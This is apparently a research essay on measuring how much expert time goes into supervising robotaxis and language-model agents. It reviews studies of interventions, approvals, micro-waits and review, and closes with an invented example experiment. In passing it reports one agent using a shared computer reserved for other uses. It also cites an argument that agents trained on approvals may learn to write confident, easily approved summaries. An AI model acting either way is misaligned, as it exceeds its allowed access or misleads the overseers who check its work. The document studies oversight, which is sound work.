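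A company also has to employ more people than it has on duty at any one time. Keeping 70 positions filled around the clock takes almost 300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and breaks. At May Mobility, another of the seven companies, a remote assistant's shift of eight and a quarter hours includes just under seven hours of active working time. Waymo's 70 include the team that responds to collisions and coordinates towing, but not the mechanics and other local staff who keep the cars running. A company can thus reduce its remote staff, and improve its staffing ratio, by sending someone to the car more often.

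A high ratio can also come from people answering too quickly. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Nothing indicates that haste caused this mistake, but the case shows that a short interaction can still fail.

Average figures also don't show when many cars need help at once. The queueing example above assumed that agents run into trouble independently, but a power outage can disable traffic lights across a city. In December 2025, Waymo cars stalled and blocked intersections during a blackout in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets under new DMV rules*. A company has to staff for such peaks or accept that cars will sometimes wait. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote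 staff's workload in real time and, when necessary, brings in more staff, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of cars available to riders.

A California bill, SB 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, CBS News reports. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. A single limit on cars per operator would treat cars that need one-minute calls the same as cars that need five-minute calls, though one person could handle several times as many of the former. A limit on how long cars wait for help would allow for this difference, and companies could meet it by hiring more operators or by building cars that need less of their time.

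## Do counts mislead for language-model agents too?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as editing files, running code or sending messages. Its supervisor usually steers it by typing rather than by taking over the controls, as she would with a robot, so the number of interventions can refer to several things.

### Five kinds of intervention

| Kind | Who starts it | What the supervisor does | Time a log can miss |
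|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | agent | allows or refuses a proposed action | reading the proposal |
| Answer | agent | supplies a choice, a fact or a password | finding the answer |
| Interruption | supervisor | stops the agent while it works | watching beforehand |
| Correction | supervisor | changes the instructions or the work | finding the mistake |
| Review | supervisor | reads the finished work | often all of it |

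An evaluation that counted only the stretches when a person controls the agent, as the web-agent study did, would miss most of these. Review is the hardest to count because reading leaves little trace in a log. If the supervisor finds nothing to correct, review is a form of watching time, even though the agent has already stopped.

Approvals have the opposite problem, since a log can contain hundreds from a supervisor who paid little attention. The software developer Simon Willison argues that people tire of confirmations, and that asking them to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. An approval can take a second or several minutes, depending on whether supervisors read what they are approving.

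### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

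Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

The two trends make the count depend on which interventions it includes. Suppose two developers each supervise 100 turns of 45 seconds. The first approves four actions per turn and interrupts five turns. The second uses automatic approval and interrupts nine.

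| | Approves each action | Approves automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 400 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| All interventions | 405 | 9 |
| Time the agent worked | 75 min | 75 min |

The second developer intervenes 80% more often than the first if we count only interruptions, but 98% less often if we also count approvals. The first developer has to respond about every eleven seconds, so she can hardly leave during the 75 minutes. The second developer's counts would be the same whether she watched for the whole 75 minutes or only a small part of them.

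Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively and step in when something goes wrong. The company didn't measure this monitoring, and it acknowledges that the rise could instead come from experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more human input.

Interruptions don't always mean that the agent made a mistake, either. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help to continue alone, so the interruption ended the supervision. Claude assigned these reasons because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

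Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. These stops are expert queries, and they differ in what they demand:

| Reason the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
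| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A user may be able to clarify a request in one sentence. Supplying test results could take much longer, because she may have to run the program, reproduce a fault and copy the output. Both count as one query. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions, which add to the count, and may not stop at the right moments, so the count can also omit questions it should have asked.

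Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell 39% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the average intervention had become 64% longer, the staff would have spent the same active time per session as before.

### Equal numbers of questions, unequal effort

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested whether the number of questions reflects how tiring a conversation is. They proposed a score called *user-attention cost*, which starts with one point per question and adds up to two more:

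cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here a language model rates how easy the question is to read and answer (r, from 0 to 20) and how valuable it is (v, from 0 to 10). A question has high value if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. The agent asks one question in each of the following cases, but the penalty is 1.2 points for a clear, necessary question (r = 18, v = 9) and 2.4 points for a confusing, avoidable one (r = 8, v = 2).

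To check the score against human judgement, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions and similar lengths, but their scores differed by at least half a point. Leaving out ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring in 75% of their answers.

The value of the questions explained most of this. Ranking by value alone agreed with the annotators 73.6% of the time. Ranking by the number of words in the questions agreed 56.7% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, so the annotators apparently minded low-value questions more than long ones.

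In the other 60 pairs, the number of questions differed. Annotators judged the questions more burdensome in the conversation that had more of them in 90.8% of answers, but found that conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%. The count was therefore a much better guide to the burden of the questions than to the burden of the whole conversation.

The annotators only read the conversations, and nobody timed them. Someone who has to answer the questions herself might be more bothered by a question that requires finding an old receipt than by a silly one she can dismiss. The result is also based on two people's judgements of selected pairs. It supports the claim that equal counts can hide unequal effort, but it doesn't measure the difference in minutes.

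Zhang and colleagues also compared how much agents gained from asking questions. In simulated telephone-company support, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions, which raised its task score by 5.5 points over asking none, or about one point per question. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 points per question.

Asking few questions can also be a bad sign. In a shopping task, the simulated customers withheld an average of 7.1 requirements, such as a price limit, until the agent asked about them. Agents with no limit on questions still discovered only 31% of these requirements. A low count in this task mostly meant that the agent had not asked questions it needed to ask, and a real customer might have spent more time returning the wrong product than answering another question.

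### Nine interventions and an hour or two a day

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. The agent tested about 100 ideas, one at a time. For each, it proposed a change, edited the code, submitted a training job and recorded the result.

The researchers list nine interventions over ten weeks, fewer than one a week. These included issuing the original brief, giving the agent access to published papers, pointing out that progress had stalled, moving it to harder problems and finally ending the project.

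But in an appendix on costs, Safdar and Saadeldin add approximately one to two hours a day of "passive oversight" during active phases. They spent this time monitoring the agent for failures and getting it working again when it was stuck. If the active phases filled all ten weeks and they watched only on weekdays, that is 50 to 100 hours, or about 5.5 to 11 hours per listed intervention.

If writing and discussing each of the nine interventions took two hours, they would add 18 hours, and oversight would still make up roughly three-quarters or more of the total. The agent spent about 90% of the ten weeks waiting for its jobs to start or finish, so it was active for about 168 hours. On these assumptions, the researchers spent 30% to 60% as long overseeing the agent as it was active.

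The table also undercounts the interventions. The agent twice tried to train a network on a shared computer reserved for other uses, and it sometimes mistook waiting jobs for running ones. The team wrote small programs to prevent both errors, but the table omits both fixes. Safdar and Saadeldin describe the table as a complete record, but they also describe its entries as strategic, which may be why it leaves out such fixes.

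Some of the listed interventions probably took longer than they appear to. Someone had to follow the agent's results long enough to notice a plateau before telling the agent about it. The log would show a short change to the brief, although most of the work was reading dozens of experiments.

The figure of one to two hours is an estimate from one project with one agent, and the researchers give no method for logging it. Even if the true figure were half an hour a day, oversight would total 25 hours over 50 weekdays, more than the 18 hours assumed for the nine interventions.

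### Which interventions happen only once?

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, describe a system that directs several language models through a research project, from the first idea to the finished paper. They used it to study how molecules on the surface of copper-zinc alloys, which help produce methanol, change the arrangement of the metal atoms. The project took about two weeks and needed 16 human interventions:

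| Intervention | Number | Would a similar project need it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | yes |
| Local correction | 3 | probably not |
| Method constraint | 1 | probably not |
| Change of goal | 2 | probably |
| Approval or decision at a fork | 9 | probably |

Fei and colleagues turned each technical fix into a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions for the agents, and report that none of these problems came back. The last column therefore reflects that the four technical interventions are needed only once if the skills keep working, while the other twelve depend on the research question.

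Suppose a technical fix takes four hours, because someone has to find the fault and write the skill, while each of the others takes 20 minutes.

| | First project | Each later project | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 16 | 12 | 25% |
| Active time | 20 hours | 4 hours | 80% |

With these durations, the count would greatly understate how much active time the second project saves. If the fixes took ten minutes and the strategic decisions two hours, the count would overstate the saving, since active time would fall by less than 3%. Fei and colleagues give the number of interventions but not their durations, so either could be true. They also ran only one project, which can show that a fix lasted two weeks but not that it would work with new equipment or another material.

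The system doesn't allow people to edit files or steer the agents off the record, so its count should be more complete than Safdar and Saadeldin's. But specialists also supplied the knowledge behind the original skills before the project began, and others checked the main scientific claims in the finished paper. The 16 interventions don't include separate entries for either. Fei and colleagues' collaborators estimate that a similar project would take an experienced PhD researcher one to two months, compared with about two weeks for MatHarness. This compares a person's working time with the system's running time and leaves out the hours people spent supervising it.

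An evaluator could also report how many steps an agent takes before someone intervenes. MatHarness used software tools 13,679 times, or about 855 times per intervention. But a step can be opening a file or starting a long simulation, and the main simulations took an average of five hours on a graphics processor. There was one intervention every 21 hours on average, which better indicates whether the supervisor could do other work. Such long runs may be unusual in practice. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in everyday use tend to be simple and supervised by people.

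### Ten times as many actions, with no clear difference in time

A count can also be high when supervision takes little extra time. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the notes that coding agents keep about a developer's preferences and a project's rules. Developers often can't tell which notes an agent has stored or is using. MemoSync displays the notes, prompts the developer to approve changes, and marks where the agent followed or ignored each note.

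The researchers recruited 136 people with experience of coding assistants and analysed the results of 132, with 44 in each of three groups. One group used MemoSync, one used an agent that managed its notes automatically, and one shared an ordinary text file with the agent. Everyone used the same coding agent to build two web applications over four sessions, which took a median of 131 minutes including questionnaires.

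| Average per person | Automatic notes | Text file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring actions | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Control actions | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |

Monitoring actions included opening the list of notes or expanding one to read it, and control actions included approving or editing a proposed note. MemoSync's users took more than ten times as many actions in total as either other group, but the researchers found no significant difference in active task time or in how demanding people considered the monitoring and control.

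The evidence of no difference is stronger for workload than for time. The researchers ran an equivalence test on the workload ratings and found that any difference was smaller than half a standard deviation. They didn't run this test for time, so some difference could remain. If each action took five seconds, the 87 or so extra actions would take about seven minutes, or roughly 5% of the median session. Variation between people could easily hide an effect of that size.

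MemoSync's users may also have saved time elsewhere, for example by repeating fewer instructions. And the other groups may have done monitoring that the software didn't record. Reading a text file already open beside the conversation takes no clicks, while MemoSync's users have to click to expand a note. Part of the difference in monitoring actions therefore comes from the interface.

In a follow-up, nine developers used MemoSync for a week on their own projects. One developer wrote a paper while the agent worked, then returned to find that the system had flagged a note the agent hadn't followed. The developer said this mistake would previously have gone unnoticed. The flag added an item to check but removed the need to search the whole output. Even so, several participants wanted fewer confirmations, especially for simple instructions and preferences they had already stated.

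### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Even when a supervisor doesn't intervene, she may be unable to use the time she spends waiting for the agent. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these periods *micro-waits*. They last from several seconds to a few minutes, and the user can't predict when they will end or whether the agent will need her. Claude Code's turns often fall in this range. Their median length is about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

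Pu and colleagues first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who regularly used agents. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running commentary hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. One person regularly missed the end of runs despite watching for it.

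Interviewees who stayed with the agent could not fully supervise it. Eleven of the 12 said they switched to other work, but they could not fully concentrate on it. The other work could also absorb them for longer than they intended, and they lost track of what the agent had done.

The researchers then observed 16 people using agents to make short videos or build small web tools. Each person did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with the normal screen and one with Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent. Sidecar points out decisions the agent made without instructions and suggests ideas to explore. It can answer questions about the agent's work but can't change it.

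| | Normal screen | Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits recorded | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 s | 72 s |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 | 7 |
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Fragmented attention (median rating, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand (median rating, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

With the normal screen, people left the agent's tab in almost half of the waits. If every wait had lasted 76 seconds, they would have spent just under a minute on other tabs each time they left. They used that time to answer messages, look at lunch menus or shop for a gift. Ten of the 16 people were not quite happy with how they had spent their waits.

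One participant described the effect as "your vigilance is everywhere," and Pu and colleagues call this state *divided monitoring*. In an ordinary interruption, a person puts one task aside, does another and then returns. During a micro-wait, she has to keep both in mind because the agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. The technician with the robot arm could concentrate on her orders because she trusted its alarm, but a developer without a reliable alert has to keep checking.

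Watching time is hard to define when people divide their attention while monitoring an agent. For a 76-second wait with no interventions, watching time is at most 49 seconds if we exclude the 35% of the wait spent on other tabs, but the full 76 seconds if we include all the time the person felt she had to keep checking. The log of open tabs isn't enough to measure watching time, since one participant kept the agent's tab open while looking at a phone.

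People using Sidecar stayed on the agent's tab for more of each wait and found the task more mentally demanding, but their attention felt less divided and they reported making more progress. Six people used Sidecar to notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Some of their extra time therefore went into better supervision and some into planning the next step, which they would have had to do anyway.

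Participants worked on assigned tasks in a single session and shared their screens with a researcher, which may have encouraged them to stay with the agent. Five said Sidecar's novelty had affected how much they used it. At their own desks, people might leave more often or lose interest in the suggestions.

People can also respond to short waits by running several agents at once, as four participants said they did. If an agent works for 76 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the person's time, Olsen and Goodrich's formula gives a fan-out of about 3.5, assuming no agent has to wait.

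### Which studies measured time?

None of these studies separately timed watching, switching and active work.

| Study | What the researchers timed | Evidence about the supervisor's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the agent's turns | inferred from interruptions |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Ask Less, Ask Better*) | nothing | annotators' judgements of conversations |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | the project and its training jobs | the researchers' estimate of hours per day |
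| Fei and colleagues | the project and its simulations | none in hours |
| Zhang and colleagues (*MemoSync*) | active task time | logged actions and workload ratings |
| Pu and colleagues | waits and time on each tab | open tabs, ratings and interviews |

*MemoSync* and the micro-wait study come closest to measuring supervision time, because their software timed what people did. But active task time doesn't separate supervision from the rest of the task, and a tab can be open without anyone looking at it.

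The same difficulty affects larger figures. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Those hours could include writing instructions, watching the agent, reading its code and doing other work while it runs. If half of them were supervision, a team of ten would spend 100 hours a week supervising, or two and a half full-time jobs.

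## How should an experiment measure expert time?

An experiment that measures expert time has to separate watching, switching and active work, and no single instrument can do that.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control log | each takeover, answer and approval | watching, reading and thinking |
| Clock | the length of the session | what the person did during it |
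| Screen recording | what was on the screen, second by second | thinking, and anything away from the screen |
| Eye tracking or window focus | where the person looked, or which window was open | whether she was paying attention |
| Second task | how much capacity supervision left over | what used up the rest |
| Workload questionnaire | how demanding the work felt | how long it took |
| Simulated expert | the number of actions over many runs | switching, fatigue and lapses of attention |

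Neither a control log nor a clock would show whether the technician was watching the robot arm or reading the news during the quiet parts of her first half-hour.

Measuring switching time requires several timestamps. Suppose an agent calls for help, and the supervisor spends 20 seconds finishing a sentence in her own document before opening the agent's window. She first acts 30 seconds later, works for two minutes, hands back control, and resumes typing in her document 30 seconds after that. Her switching time is one minute and her active time is two minutes, and the first 20 seconds count as neither.

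In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements, heart and breathing data, and typing of 36 people who checked a coding agent's work, some of which contained hidden mistakes. Neither the eye movements nor the heart and breathing data reliably distinguished people who fixed a mistake from people who missed it, but pauses in typing did. People went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the mistake, compared with 43% where they missed it. An experimenter who treated pauses as free time would therefore have recorded less work on the tasks where people fixed the mistake.

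To measure expert time with a second task, the experimenter first measures how fast a person does that task alone, then how fast she does it while supervising. If she checks 40 invoices an hour alone and 28 while supervising, supervision took about 30% of her capacity, or 18 minutes of the hour. This works only if checking invoices doesn't make her supervise less carefully. Participants also need to do the second task under every method being compared. In the ThriftyDAgger study, the second task was a card game, which participants played only with the agent-gated methods.

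The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a widely used workload questionnaire. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, their frustration, and how well they think they did. The ratings usually run from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning a heavier load or poorer performance. In the full version, people also compare the six items in pairs, and the items they choose most often count for more in the average. Many researchers skip this step and use the plain average. A score of 50 can describe ten tiring minutes or three tiring hours, so it can supplement a measure of time but not replace one.

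Simulated experts help researchers decide which systems to test on people, since a program can repeat a session hundreds of times. But the researchers then have to assume a switching time, and should report results for a range of times, including long ones.

### What labelled screen recordings can show

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used screen recordings in a trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% shorter. An experiment that relies only on people's estimates of the time saved may therefore get even the direction of the effect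 wrong.

The 19% relies on the hours that developers reported for each task. To find out where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, which makes roughly 51,000 steps. The labels distinguished eight activities:

- writing code
- testing and debugging
- reading or searching for information
- managing files and the working environment
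- writing prompts for the AI
- waiting for the AI
- reviewing what it produced
- doing nothing visible, or something unrelated

When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. In a two-hour task, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and five minutes of waiting. A log of prompts would record almost none of this time.

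Developers also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when they could use AI. The recordings can't show whether an idle developer was thinking about the AI's code or taking a break, because the screen is still in both cases.

Becker and colleagues labelled 128 recordings but analysed only 74. They dropped cases where developers had broken the rules on AI use, where more than 10% of the recording was faulty, or where the recorded and reported times differed by more than 20%. The last filter makes the remaining data cleaner, but it removes the cases that would show how inaccurate reported hours can be. An evaluator should publish how much recorded and reported times differ before dropping any recordings. Labelling is slow, so a smaller team could label a random sample of sessions and use logs for the rest.

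### Time shared between several agents

Recording hours became harder once developers started to run agents in the background. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Some said it was hard to report how long a task had taken because they had done unrelated work while the agent ran. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

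The raw results suggest, though not conclusively, that AI was now saving time. Tasks took developers from the first trial 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and took new recruits 4% less. METR was more worried that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. An experiment that compares two ways of supervising the same agent should suffer less from this problem, since nobody has to work without the agent.

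A separate analysis by METR (2026) offers a rule for counting time that a person splits among several agents. It covers 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven staff members in January 2026. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counts once, even if the person wrote to several agents during it.

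This method counts ten minutes, not thirty, when a developer messages three agents between 9:00 and 9:10. But if she types only "yes" at 9:25, it counts ten minutes for a few seconds' work, and if she then reads code from 9:30 to 10:00 without typing, it counts none of that time. The method also depends on distinguishing messages a person typed from messages one agent wrote to another. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes in making this distinction.

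An experiment should count each minute of the person's time once, even if it has better instruments than ten-minute windows. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour. She spends 12, 8 and 4 minutes on them individually, 21 minutes monitoring all three, and 15 minutes on her own work. Her expert time is 45 minutes, whereas adding up the three agents' running times would give 180.

An evaluator who needs a figure for each agent can split the 21 shared minutes equally, which gives totals of 19, 15 and 11 minutes. That split is arbitrary, so it is safer to divide the session's total time by the number of tasks completed. For the same reason, an experiment should randomly assign a way of working to each session rather than to each task. METR likewise recommends that future trials let people work on several tasks at once.

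### Time on call, setup and later review

Time on call should count in full if the supervisor can't use it for anything else. A safety driver's quiet hours therefore count, as do those of a remote assistant who has to answer within seconds. If the supervisor can do other work while on call, only the capacity she loses to supervision should count. An experiment can measure that loss by giving her a second task. An evaluator should still list the remaining on-call hours separately, because an organisation has to staff them.

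Supervision also starts before the agent begins its task. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents in their work. The developers listed things an agent must never delete, wrote files of standing instructions and drafted plans with the agent. One developer described "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating" the instruction file.

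Setup counts as expert time because it is needed to use the agent. Each task's share depends on how many tasks use the same setup. Four hours of setup add 24 minutes to each of ten tasks, but only 2.4 minutes to each of a hundred. An evaluator should report both the total and the share per task, so that readers can recalculate the share for the number of tasks they expect to run. The total should include tuning, such as the reruns that Hoque and colleagues needed to find LazyDAgger's thresholds.

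An experiment should keep measuring expert time until someone accepts the work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts too. Three ten-minute reviews take half an hour of expert time, even if the log contains only two short requests for a fix.

A second reviewer's time counts as well. In METR's first trial, developers reported the hours they worked before and after a colleague reviewed their code. The total includes time spent on any changes the colleague asked for, but not the time the colleague spent reading.

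### The ratio of work displaced to time spent

Expert time is a cost, and a supervisor may also want to know what she gets for it. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes dividing the human work that an agent saves by the human time it takes up:

leverage = human work displaced / (planning time + interruption time + review time)

Suppose a task would take a person ten hours. With an agent, she spends 30 minutes planning it, answers four questions for five minutes each and reviews the result for 40 minutes. That is an hour and a half, so the leverage is 10 divided by 1.5, or about 6.7. If the same plan serves 20 similar tasks, planning takes a minute and a half per task, and leverage rises to almost 9.8. For such cases, Loosmore uses a second ratio, which is all the work displaced in a period divided by all the hours the person spent during that period. He adds that a recurring task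 may need upkeep, because the systems around it change.

The three times in the denominator depend on each other. The agent needs a certain amount of information to succeed, and if the plan leaves some of it out, the expert has to supply it later by answering a question or making a correction. An experiment that timed only the planning could therefore count time as saved when the expert spent it on the review instead.

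The formula for a single task doesn't include time spent watching the agent. If the person in the example also watched the agent for two hours, counting that time would lower her leverage from 6.7 to 2.9. Loosmore also assumes that the task succeeds, and the paper contains no measurements.

The hardest part to measure is the time an expert would have spent without the agent, because no expert did the work. METR's transcript analysis used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates. The resulting time-savings ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven staff members. METR regards these ratios as rough upper limits on the real gain, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped.

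This uncertainty matters less when an experiment compares two ways of supervising agents on the same tasks. If both produce equally good results, the work displaced is the same and cancels out of the ratio of their leverages. That ratio then depends only on expert time, which an experimenter can observe.

### The same minutes from different supervisors

A supervisor's skill can change the figures as much as the system does. Jiang and colleagues had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once per tunnel system by marking a point for the robot to go to. The session then ended, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

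The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who more often gave the robot time to free itself. The robot explored significantly more area with help from the intermediate or experienced operators than it did alone, but the novices' help made no significant difference. In one of the tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help.

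Because interventions were limited to one, their number couldn't distinguish novices from experts. Novices also spent less time watching, so by either measure they would look at least as efficient as the experts. Self-reported confidence wouldn't have separated the groups either, since novices rated theirs at 7.0 out of 10 and experts at 6.8. With only five experts, the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain, but an experiment should at least report how experienced its supervisors were. Ideally, the same people would use both systems, in a varied order, so that differences in skill affect both equally.

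The same person's minutes also differ in value. Psychologists call the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long watch *vigilance*. In a 1940s experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. An hour of watching at the end of a shift may therefore give less protection than an hour at the start, although both count as one hour on a timesheet.

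Checking an agent's work may involve a similar lapse. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had just seen the agent visibly fail fixed 12 of the next 24 hidden mistakes. If the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop may be partly chance. The share of hidden mistakes that people fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, so attention didn't simply decline over the session.

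Reporting unweighted minutes by type, along with the workload ratings and session length, is more informative than multiplying tiring minutes by some factor, because the factor would be a guess.

### When low expert time means careless oversight

The most serious objection to expert time as a measure is that a supervisor can reduce it by doing the job badly, for example by approving everything without reading it.

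People also do this without noticing. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of their 36 participants six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have returned to zero.

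| Tasks with a hidden mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| All with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| Person did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Person tested something specific to the task | 40 |
| Test produced evidence of the mistake | 35 |
| Person recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Person fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more mistakes by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Most people who missed a mistake had therefore done some checking. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the missed cases.

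People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, or about 7.8 minutes overall. Suppose a new interface made people less careful, so that they fixed only 20% of the mistakes, but the two averages stayed the same. The overall average would fall to 6.8 minutes. An evaluator who measured only time would report a saving of about 12%, all of it because people missed more mistakes. The five-minute difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more mistakes, because some of that time presumably went into fixing them.

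Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who described similar shortcuts. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many treated its plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the result. They also tended to trust the agent most with work they knew least about. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

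Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these habits as laziness, since nobody could read everything an agent produces. Some interviewees deliberately varied their level of care, reading every line of code for a shared system but letting the agent "run wild" on a prototype. A low figure for expert time can therefore reflect good judgement in one project and negligence in another. The interviewees gave agents fairly small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so other developers may supervise differently.

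Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. Like Willison, they expect people to tire of approving requests. They add that supervisors get less practice when an agent does the work, and so become less able to recognise its mistakes. If developers then train the agent on these supervisors' approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. On this view, a month-to-month fall in expert time could mean that supervision is getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

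Their paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI such as essay writing, and users' own accounts, so it can't show how quickly a supervisor of agents loses her skill. A shorter review can also mean that the agent has improved or that she has learned where to look, and review time alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

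### Reporting time with errors caught

An experiment should report how well people supervised as well as how long they took. The experimenter can plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the supervisor finds. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors in everyday use, where missing one could prompt a break or more training. They warn that this amounts to monitoring employees, and that people may start to work towards the measure instead of its purpose.

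Planted errors need some care:

- Both systems need the same errors, or equally difficult ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed a hidden mistake ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.
- Errors should be rare. One participant became suspicious after learning of a failure and checked the later tasks more thoroughly, so frequent errors would make people more careful than they are at work.
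- They should appear both early and late in a session, to reveal any decline in attention.
- The experimenter should also count how often people reject correct work, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.
- Someone has to remove the errors that nobody caught before anyone uses the work.

The two systems should also complete the tasks equally well. If one succeeds more often, the evaluator can let people keep working until the results meet a fixed standard and compare how long that takes. Expert time per success is a simpler alternative, but it counts a failure only as wasted time, which is wrong when failures do damage.

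The table below reports an invented experiment. Twelve developers each supervise two versions of a coding agent on matched sets of ten tasks, with five planted errors in each set. The old version requests approval for every step. The new one calls the developers only when it decides it needs help, and they do other work in the meantime. In a third session, they supervise the new version on another matched set and review its work with a longer checklist. Setup takes 20 minutes for the old version and 80 for the new one. Each setup serves 40 tasks, so a quarter of its time counts toward each ten-task session.

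| Invented figures, average per session | Old version | New version | New version, longer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions while the agent runs | 64 | 9 | 9 |
| Setup, share of total | 5 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Watching | 70 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Switching | 10 min | 18 min | 18 min |
| Active time | 35 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Later review | 40 min | 32 min | 55 min |
| **Expert time** | **160 min** | **100 min** | **123 min** |
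| On call but free for other work | 0 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Tasks completed correctly | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Expert time per correct task | 20 min | 12.5 min | 15.4 min |
| Planted errors caught | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct work rejected | 0.5 cases | 0.4 cases | 0.5 cases |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 62 | 41 | 47 |

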